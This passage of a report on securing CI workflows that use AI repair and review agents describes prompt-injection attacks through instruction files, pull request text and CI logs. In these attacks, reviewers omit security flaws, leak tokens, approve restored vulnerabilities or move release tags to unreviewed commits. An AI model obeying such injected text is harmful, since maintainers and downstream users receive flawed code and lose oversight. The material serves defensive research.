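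A built-in AI reviewer raises the same problem. GitHub's documentation describes Copilot's code review as producing comments and suggested changes, but a public preview now also lets it approve pull requests. GitHub had already extended these reviews to pull requests opened by bots and by Copilot's own coding agent. Copilot has to review again if someone adds to the pull request after its approval. This is consistent with the principle that an endorsement covers only what the reviewer saw, but it doesn't address the low integrity of the reviewer's input. Copilot's reviews also gave little clear warning of the harmful patches in the experiment by Przymus and colleagues, so its approval shouldn't replace a maintainer's.

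An agent may be able to choose its reviewer. GitHub has a staged output that requests reviews from a list of people or bots, and the list can include Copilot. If Copilot's approval counts, a hijacked agent that can choose between Copilot and a careful maintainer will choose Copilot. The maintainers should name the reviewer in the workflow's settings so that the agent can't choose.

Many projects let administrators bypass required reviews in an emergency. If the agent uses an administrator's token, or the project exempts the agent's account to get past a failed run, the required review no longer restrains the agent. Small projects are particularly likely to do this because a second reviewer may not be available when a fix is urgent. It would be safer for a person to use the exemption by hand for one named patch, and for the project to keep a record of it.

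### People who approve without reading

A required review also fails if the reviewer approves the patch without reading it. In *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub asks people to check Copilot's pull requests thoroughly before merging, but no setting can enforce this.

Evidence on how carefully maintainers review an agent's patches is weak. The experiments with hostile bug reports involved no real merge decisions, and the experts who examined the patches for Przymus and colleagues were looking for attacks, whereas a maintainer with ten ordinary fixes to review is mostly checking whether each one works. Maintainers may also become less careful when an agent is usually right. GitHub's decision to make approval of Copilot's workflow runs optional suggests that even a brief check feels burdensome when agents produce many changes.

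Better information could make reviews faster without making them less careful. GitHub links each of Copilot's commits to a log of the session that produced it, so a reviewer can see what the agent read before it wrote the code. Liu and Xie's system groups related patches and supplies the evidence and test results for each group. Because the repair rate rose only slightly, they conclude that the system's main value is a process that people can inspect and control. They did not test whether reviewers given this information would detect a hostile patch.

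A hijacked agent can also write a convincing reason for removing the limit on years, and a reviewer who reads it first may look at the code with that reason in mind. The date library's maintainers could read the changed lines before the description, and have the submission job list facts that don't depend on the agent's account, such as which security fixes the patch touches. Capping the agent's open pull requests would also help, since a queue of 40 patches encourages reviewers to hurry.

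Maintainers can measure how well their project reviews patches by testing it. With the team's agreement, one maintainer could occasionally submit a patch that undoes an old security fix, and stop it before release if nobody notices. The team would learn more about its own reviews from a few such trials than from a general study, though reviewers who expect a test may be more careful than usual.

### The case for automatic merging

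GitHub's specification states the main argument against reviewing everything: "Manual approval gates create bottlenecks, defeating automation's purpose." A maintainer who has to study every corrected typo saves little time by using an agent. Delay also weakens security, because users remain exposed to a known vulnerability until someone merges the fix.

Projects already merge some automated changes without a person's review. The web framework project Fastify maintains a component that merges Dependabot's updates. An addition to the component's instructions, proposed on GitHub, would tell users to turn on the setting that lets workflows create and approve pull requests, or to supply a custom token. Dependabot makes a narrow and predictable kind of change, so merging its updates without review is much easier to defend than doing the same for an agent that can rewrite any function.

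jsweep, an agent in GitHub's own project, makes small improvements to JavaScript code. In one case, it moved duplicated text-handling code into a shared function. GitHub describes the work as low-stakes and frequent. Each pull request is small, carries labels that tell reviewers what to expect, and expires after two days. jsweep opens every one as a draft and may not override this. It is therefore an example of making review cheap rather than removing it, and GitHub reports that people have merged many of its changes.

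Defenders of automatic merging usually rely on conditions such as small changes, a narrow purpose, passing tests and easy reversal. These limit accidental damage but are much weaker against an attacker. The patch that removes the date library's limit on years deletes two lines, passes most tests and is easy to reverse once someone notices it.

The integrity rule classifies changes by what influenced them, not by their size. A scheduled clean-up agent that reads only the main branch can keep a high integrity level, so the rule doesn't stop it from merging its own work. A two-line repair based on a stranger's report gets the level "none". But a high level doesn't make a change correct, and the main branch may contain hostile text that a maintainer accepted without noticing. The clean-up agent still needs good tests, and separation of duty would still require someone else to approve its work.

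Dependabot's updates don't clearly pass the integrity rule either. The bot is trustworthy, but other people publish the new package versions, and one of them may be an attacker. A project that had automatically merged and installed the altered release of Cline's tool within hours would have accepted the attacker's change. Waiting a few days before merging would usually give others time to find such a release, but it would also delay security fixes.

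Some changes can merge safely even when an agent wrote them after reading hostile text, because an ordinary program can verify everything that matters about them. If the agent reformats `src/leap.py`, for example, a checker could confirm that the old and new files have the same structure apart from spacing, and that every comment and string is identical. The project would then rely on the checker rather than the agent. Regenerating a lock file in a trusted job is similar, provided that the maintainers have approved the packages it lists.

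Few real repairs qualify, because a repair is meant to change what the program does. No general checker can establish that moving a date from 29 February to 1 March is the right choice. The date library's maintainers could have verified formatting changes merged automatically and read every other change to `src/` themselves. This slows down some easy repairs, but nobody has shown how to identify those repairs reliably when an attacker may have written the bug report.

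### Approving a release

Automatic merging is more dangerous if every merge publishes a new version. The date library can separate the two steps by making its release job wait for a named maintainer's approval. That maintainer can compare the new version with the last release and check that a person has approved every change to the library's behaviour. If the project merges formatting changes automatically, this review also gives the maintainer a chance to notice a mistake in the checker before users install the new version.

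The release job should build exactly the commit that the maintainer approved. If it builds whatever is on the main branch when it starts, the release could include a patch merged after the approval. The release job should also sign the version, and only after the approval, so that the repair agent can't produce a signed version on its own.

The approval step protects only releases that go through this job. An attacker with a stolen publishing token can bypass it, as happened to Cline. Maintainers should therefore set the package registry to accept releases only from the approved workflow, and delete any older tokens that still allow direct uploads.

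## The restrictions compared in live workflows

Most of the evidence so far concerns one restriction at a time, and each group of researchers chose its own attacks. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues tested several restrictions against the same attacks and also checked how much useful work the agent could still do. They ran the main tests on GitHub, with real runners, tokens and sandboxes.

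### How GitInject runs an attack

For each run, GitInject creates a temporary public repository with a workflow and some source files. It then opens a pull request or an issue that contains the attack, and GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any project. Afterwards, GitInject checks whether the attack succeeded and deletes the repository. If an attack leaves a trace, such as a token in a comment, ordinary code looks for it through GitHub's API, so injected text can't influence the verdict. If an attack is meant to make a review omit a flaw, a language model judges the review, and the researchers checked each of these verdicts by hand.

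The study covers eleven attacks and five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded against at least one model. The researchers ran each combination five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always had the same outcome.

Two of the workflows review pull requests, one sorts issues and two run general assistants, so none is a repair agent. The findings about credentials and instruction files apply to repair agents too, because they run on the same products and runners. The findings about reviewers matter to any project that has an AI check its repair agent's patches. The measurements of usefulness apply less well, because all the useful tasks were reviews.

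### Instruction files in unmerged pull requests

A workflow that reviews a pull request usually copies the code onto the runner as it would look after merging, including any instruction file the pull request adds. The agent loads this file before it reads the rest of the pull request and treats it as guidance from its operator, although nobody on the project has accepted it. The model can't distinguish a stranger's file from the maintainers' own because the harness presents both in the same way.

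In one test, the pull request added code to protect a website against forged requests. The code took slightly longer to compare secret tokens when more of the token was right, so an attacker could work out a token by timing the responses. The same pull request included a file with instructions for the reviewer to leave out this kind of flaw. Claude followed the instructions and raised only points unrelated to security. In a control run without the file, it reported the flaw.

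The researchers also put the attacks in the ordinary body text of a pull request or issue. The table shows how many attacks succeeded by each route. The totals in the middle column differ because some attacks don't apply to every provider's workflows. The table omits an attack that only runs up costs.

| Model | Ordinary text | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
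| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but seven followed both instruction files. Those seven models allowed 14 direct comparisons between the two routes, and in ten of them the attack succeeded through the instruction file but failed in ordinary text. Rewording the attacks made no difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where ten paraphrases of each of two attacks all succeeded through the instruction file and all failed in the pull request's text.

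Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each the newest model tested from its maker, resisted both routes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both files. Two attacks per model are too few to establish whether better training solves the problem. Training a model to distrust instruction files also has a drawback, because maintainers need some way to give the agent guidance that it will follow.

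*GitInject* found that an instruction file could distort a review or expose the workflow token even under the `pull_request` event, which withholds the project's secrets. Stealing Google's API key, however, required the more powerful `pull_request_target`. The researchers switched Google's workflow to that event, which Google documents as an option with a security warning, and left the other GitHub workflows as their vendors published them.

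They also wrote their own Claude Code workflows for GitLab and for Hugging Face, and ran two of the attacks five times by each route.

| Attack and route | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort a review, instruction file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Distort a review, pull request text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Steal a token, instruction file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
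| Steal a token, pull request text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The instruction file worked in every workflow. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face workflow gave ordinary text the same trust as the instruction file, but did not confirm this. The results come from workflows that the researchers wrote, so they don't cover GitLab's own agent.

### What each restriction stopped and what it cost

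The comparison of restrictions uses the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four steal credentials and four distort a review, and three in each group use an instruction file. The ninth runs up the project's bill for the model. The five useful tasks are reviewing vulnerable code, noticing missing tests, recognising that an apparent secret is harmless, checking a security fix and spotting outdated documentation.

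| Restriction | Attacks that still succeed (of 9) | Useful tasks kept (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't store the checkout credential | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files from the working copy | 3 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 | 4 |
| First combination: no stored credential, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
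| Second combination: the first, plus the author filter | 0 | 3 |

A one-line change to the workflow avoids storing the checkout credential, the workflow token otherwise left in the working copy's settings. This stopped three thefts and blocked no useful tasks, because a reviewer doesn't need the stored token. It did not stop the theft of Google's API key, because that key was in another process's memory. The same change suits a repair agent with patch-only write access.

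Restricting tools stopped all four thefts, because each needed a shell command to find the credential. It did not prevent the distorted reviews, in which the agent fails to report a flaw and runs no command. It also did not stop the cost attack, which uses a pull request of the maximum length and asks for a long answer. This attack cost $1.11 per run with Opus 4.7. A run in which the model refused still cost $0.32, because the model had to process the text first.

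The lost task was one that needed a shell, so this restriction would cost a repair agent far more.

Removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used instruction files, since the agent had no file to load. But agents also read configuration in other formats. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, Claude Code Action used to read a non-Markdown list of tool servers from the pull request's copy of the code and enable every server on it. A stranger could use that list to run code on the runner and steal secrets.

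Since version 1.0.74, Claude Code Action has restored this list and its `.claude/` settings directory from the branch that the pull request targets, so it ignores the stranger's changes to them. According to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q*, projects following a moving version tag received the fix automatically, while those that had pinned an exact version had to update it themselves. Maintainers who pin a component to a commit hash therefore have to watch for security updates.

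A more selective approach would judge an instruction file by what it requests. *Aletheia* (2026) combines hostile rules with harmless ones checked by hand, and tests whether a given coding task needs the permissions a rule requests. By this test, a rule that requests network access to fix a date calculation would be suspicious.

The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they came from accounts outside the trusted list. The researchers point out that this result follows from their choice of attacks. The filter wouldn't stop an instruction file that a maintainer had already merged, and it also blocks honest users who aren't on the list. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run would stop an attack until somebody approved the run. The researchers did not score that option because the workflow would no longer be fully automatic.

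The first combination stops every attack except the cost attack and the attempt to distort a review through the pull request's text. The agent can still do four tasks, the same number as with tool restriction or Markdown removal alone, so those two restrictions probably block the same task. The researchers recommend this combination as a baseline for automatic review of outside contributions.

To compare the rows, let A be the number of attacks that succeed and U the number of useful tasks kept. Restriction x is at least as good as restriction y on both measures when

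A(x) ≤ A(y) and U(x) ≥ U(y).

By this test, not storing the credential beats having no defence, and the author filter beats every row that completes fewer than five useful tasks, including the second combination. That combination completes one task fewer than the filter alone and stops no more of the nine attacks, though it could still help against others, such as an instruction file merged earlier. A project that has to serve strangers can't use the author filter, so it must choose between removing the credential alone (6 successful attacks, 5 completed tasks) and the first combination (2 successful attacks, 4 completed tasks). With only five tasks, however, one failure lowers the usefulness score by 20 percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little.

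### Reviews that only advise

Advisory-only permissions let the agent comment on a pull request but not merge it. In the table they look worse than no defence, since all nine attacks still succeed and one useful task is lost. The score is somewhat unfair because it counts whether each attack achieved its original aim. None of the nine aimed to merge code, so the score omits the benefit of preventing automatic merges.

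But a prompt injection can still corrupt the agent's judgement. Suppose the date library's AI reviewer can only comment, and a maintainer with ten pull requests to read looks closely at the ones it criticises. If an attacker misleads the reviewer into praising a harmful patch, the maintainer will probably merge it after a glance, so in practice the reviewer decides the outcome even though it can't merge. The credential thefts also still work, because the reviewer can publish a token in a comment.

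An attacker can mislead a reviewer without an instruction file. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight review agents on 1,062 pull requests, each of which restored a vulnerability that a real project had fixed. It used 15 kinds of description, so the same code appeared with different explanations. The agents worked on a private Git server and could search the code and check the changes.

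Descriptions that relied on evidence the agent couldn't see, such as an earlier approval, were among the most effective at getting changes approved. The weaker agents rejected less than 35% of the pull requests that claimed an earlier approval. When GLM-5 approved a change on this basis, it had rejected the same code under other descriptions more than 80% of the time. Agents were better at catching false claims they could check, such as a mention of new tests that weren't in the patch.

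Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted best overall. But a reviewer that rejected every patch would have scored perfectly on rejections, so Melo and colleagues also measured how often an agent rejected a patch because of the security flaw. For one kind of memory error, Opus 4.7 did this in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%. The researchers also kept only pull requests that had fooled at least one of two weaker reviewers, which makes all the agents look worse.

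*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker more chances. The researchers made private copies of 20 real projects that use Claude Code or CodeRabbit, a specialised review tool, and restored 33 known vulnerabilities. When the changes were described neutrally, the AI reviewers rejected 29 of the 33. Stock claims of authority or safety barely helped the attacker and sometimes made the reviewer suspicious. But when the researchers revised the description after each rejection, the reviewers eventually approved 32 of the 33. Each attempt cost less than $2. An attacker can make these attempts on a private copy and submit only the version that works to the real project.

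Hiding the description from the reviewer was an effective defence. By the end of the attack, Claude Code had approved all 17 harmful changes it reviewed. It rejected 12 of them when the description was hidden, and four of the other five when the researchers also hid the commit message and code comments. It had approved the remaining one even with a neutral description. However, hiding this text also removes an honest contributor's explanation, so the reviewer may object to a deliberate change.

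The date library could use this defence for its repair agent's patches by giving the AI reviewer only the changed code.

Even without an attacker, a reviewer's warnings may be of little use. In a separate test on single files, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of vulnerable files but also 88% of the corrected versions. More than half of the model's flags they sampled on corrected files identified real, unrelated bugs. But a maintainer who gets a warning about nearly every file can't use the warnings to decide which patches to read.

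### Two attacks on agents that change code

*GitInject* describes one experiment with a repair agent but excludes it from the results. When CI fails, the workflow gives Claude the log and asks it to fix the problem. In the attack, a pull request adds a failing test whose error message contains instructions. When the repository's owner opened the pull request, Claude followed the instructions in all five runs. It wrote the missing function with a security flaw and moved a release tag to the new, unreviewed commit. Projects that load the code by that tag would then have received the flaw.

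When the researchers repeated the attack from an outsider's fork, the agent never started. The workflow checks the triggering event for a list of pull requests, which GitHub leaves empty when the event comes from a fork. The attacker therefore needs push access to the repository. This limit on who can start a run protected the release, even though the model followed the injected instructions every time it ran. Removing the agent's permission to move tags would also have protected the release, even from an attacker with push access.

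Microsoft found a real attempt to attack an agent that resolved issues in a copy of a large documentation project. The agent could search the repository, read files and open pull requests. Somebody filed an issue that looked like a feature request, and the agent opened a pull request that added hidden code to a documentation page. If anyone had merged it, the code could have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to practise. A repair agent with patch-only access would also have the powers used in this attack, so the decision to merge was the remaining safeguard.

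### Simulated benchmarks and live results

Many injection benchmarks simulate the agent's tools, which is cheaper and safer than using a real runner. To see what simulation misses, GitInject added ten attacks on CI workflows to three such benchmarks: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu.

Six of the attacks depend on details of a real runner, such as a token left in the repository's settings or the special trust given to an instruction file. The simulated tools didn't reproduce these details and returned nothing or an error, so the attacks failed in the benchmarks whatever the model did. Two other attacks succeeded in simulation but fail on a real runner, where the sandbox removes the token from the agent's environment or blocks the outgoing connection. For the remaining two, the simulated tools could behave like the real ones. One of these was the attack on the release tag, which a simulator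 would have reported as a serious vulnerability because there is no reason to build GitHub's rule about forks into it.

The researchers could compare 69 combinations of attack, model and task across all three benchmarks and the live tests. In the live tests, the attack succeeded in 14 of these and failed in 55. A benchmark that always predicted failure would have been right about 80% of the time but missed every successful attack, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here.

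The results for Progent and CaMeL described earlier also come from AgentDojo. They are good evidence of how those systems control the benchmark's tool calls, but they can't show whether a particular runner leaves a token where an allowed command can read it.

### What five runs can establish

An attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing in all five runs. The tables' zeros therefore don't show that an attack never works. When an attack fails in all n runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown rate, is

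z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For n = 5, this gives an upper limit of 43.4%, so a true success rate that high is compatible with no successes in five runs. Similarly, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%. Bringing the upper limit below 5% would have taken about 73 runs without a success.

More runs would narrow the range only for the same attack, model and workflow. They wouldn't show what happens when an attacker writes something new, as the tests of refined descriptions against Claude Code and CodeRabbit did. The vendors may also have changed their products since the tests, because the researchers told them about the vulnerabilities before publishing the attacks. Maintainers who want to rely on one of these restrictions should test it on their own workflow and repeat the test after each update.
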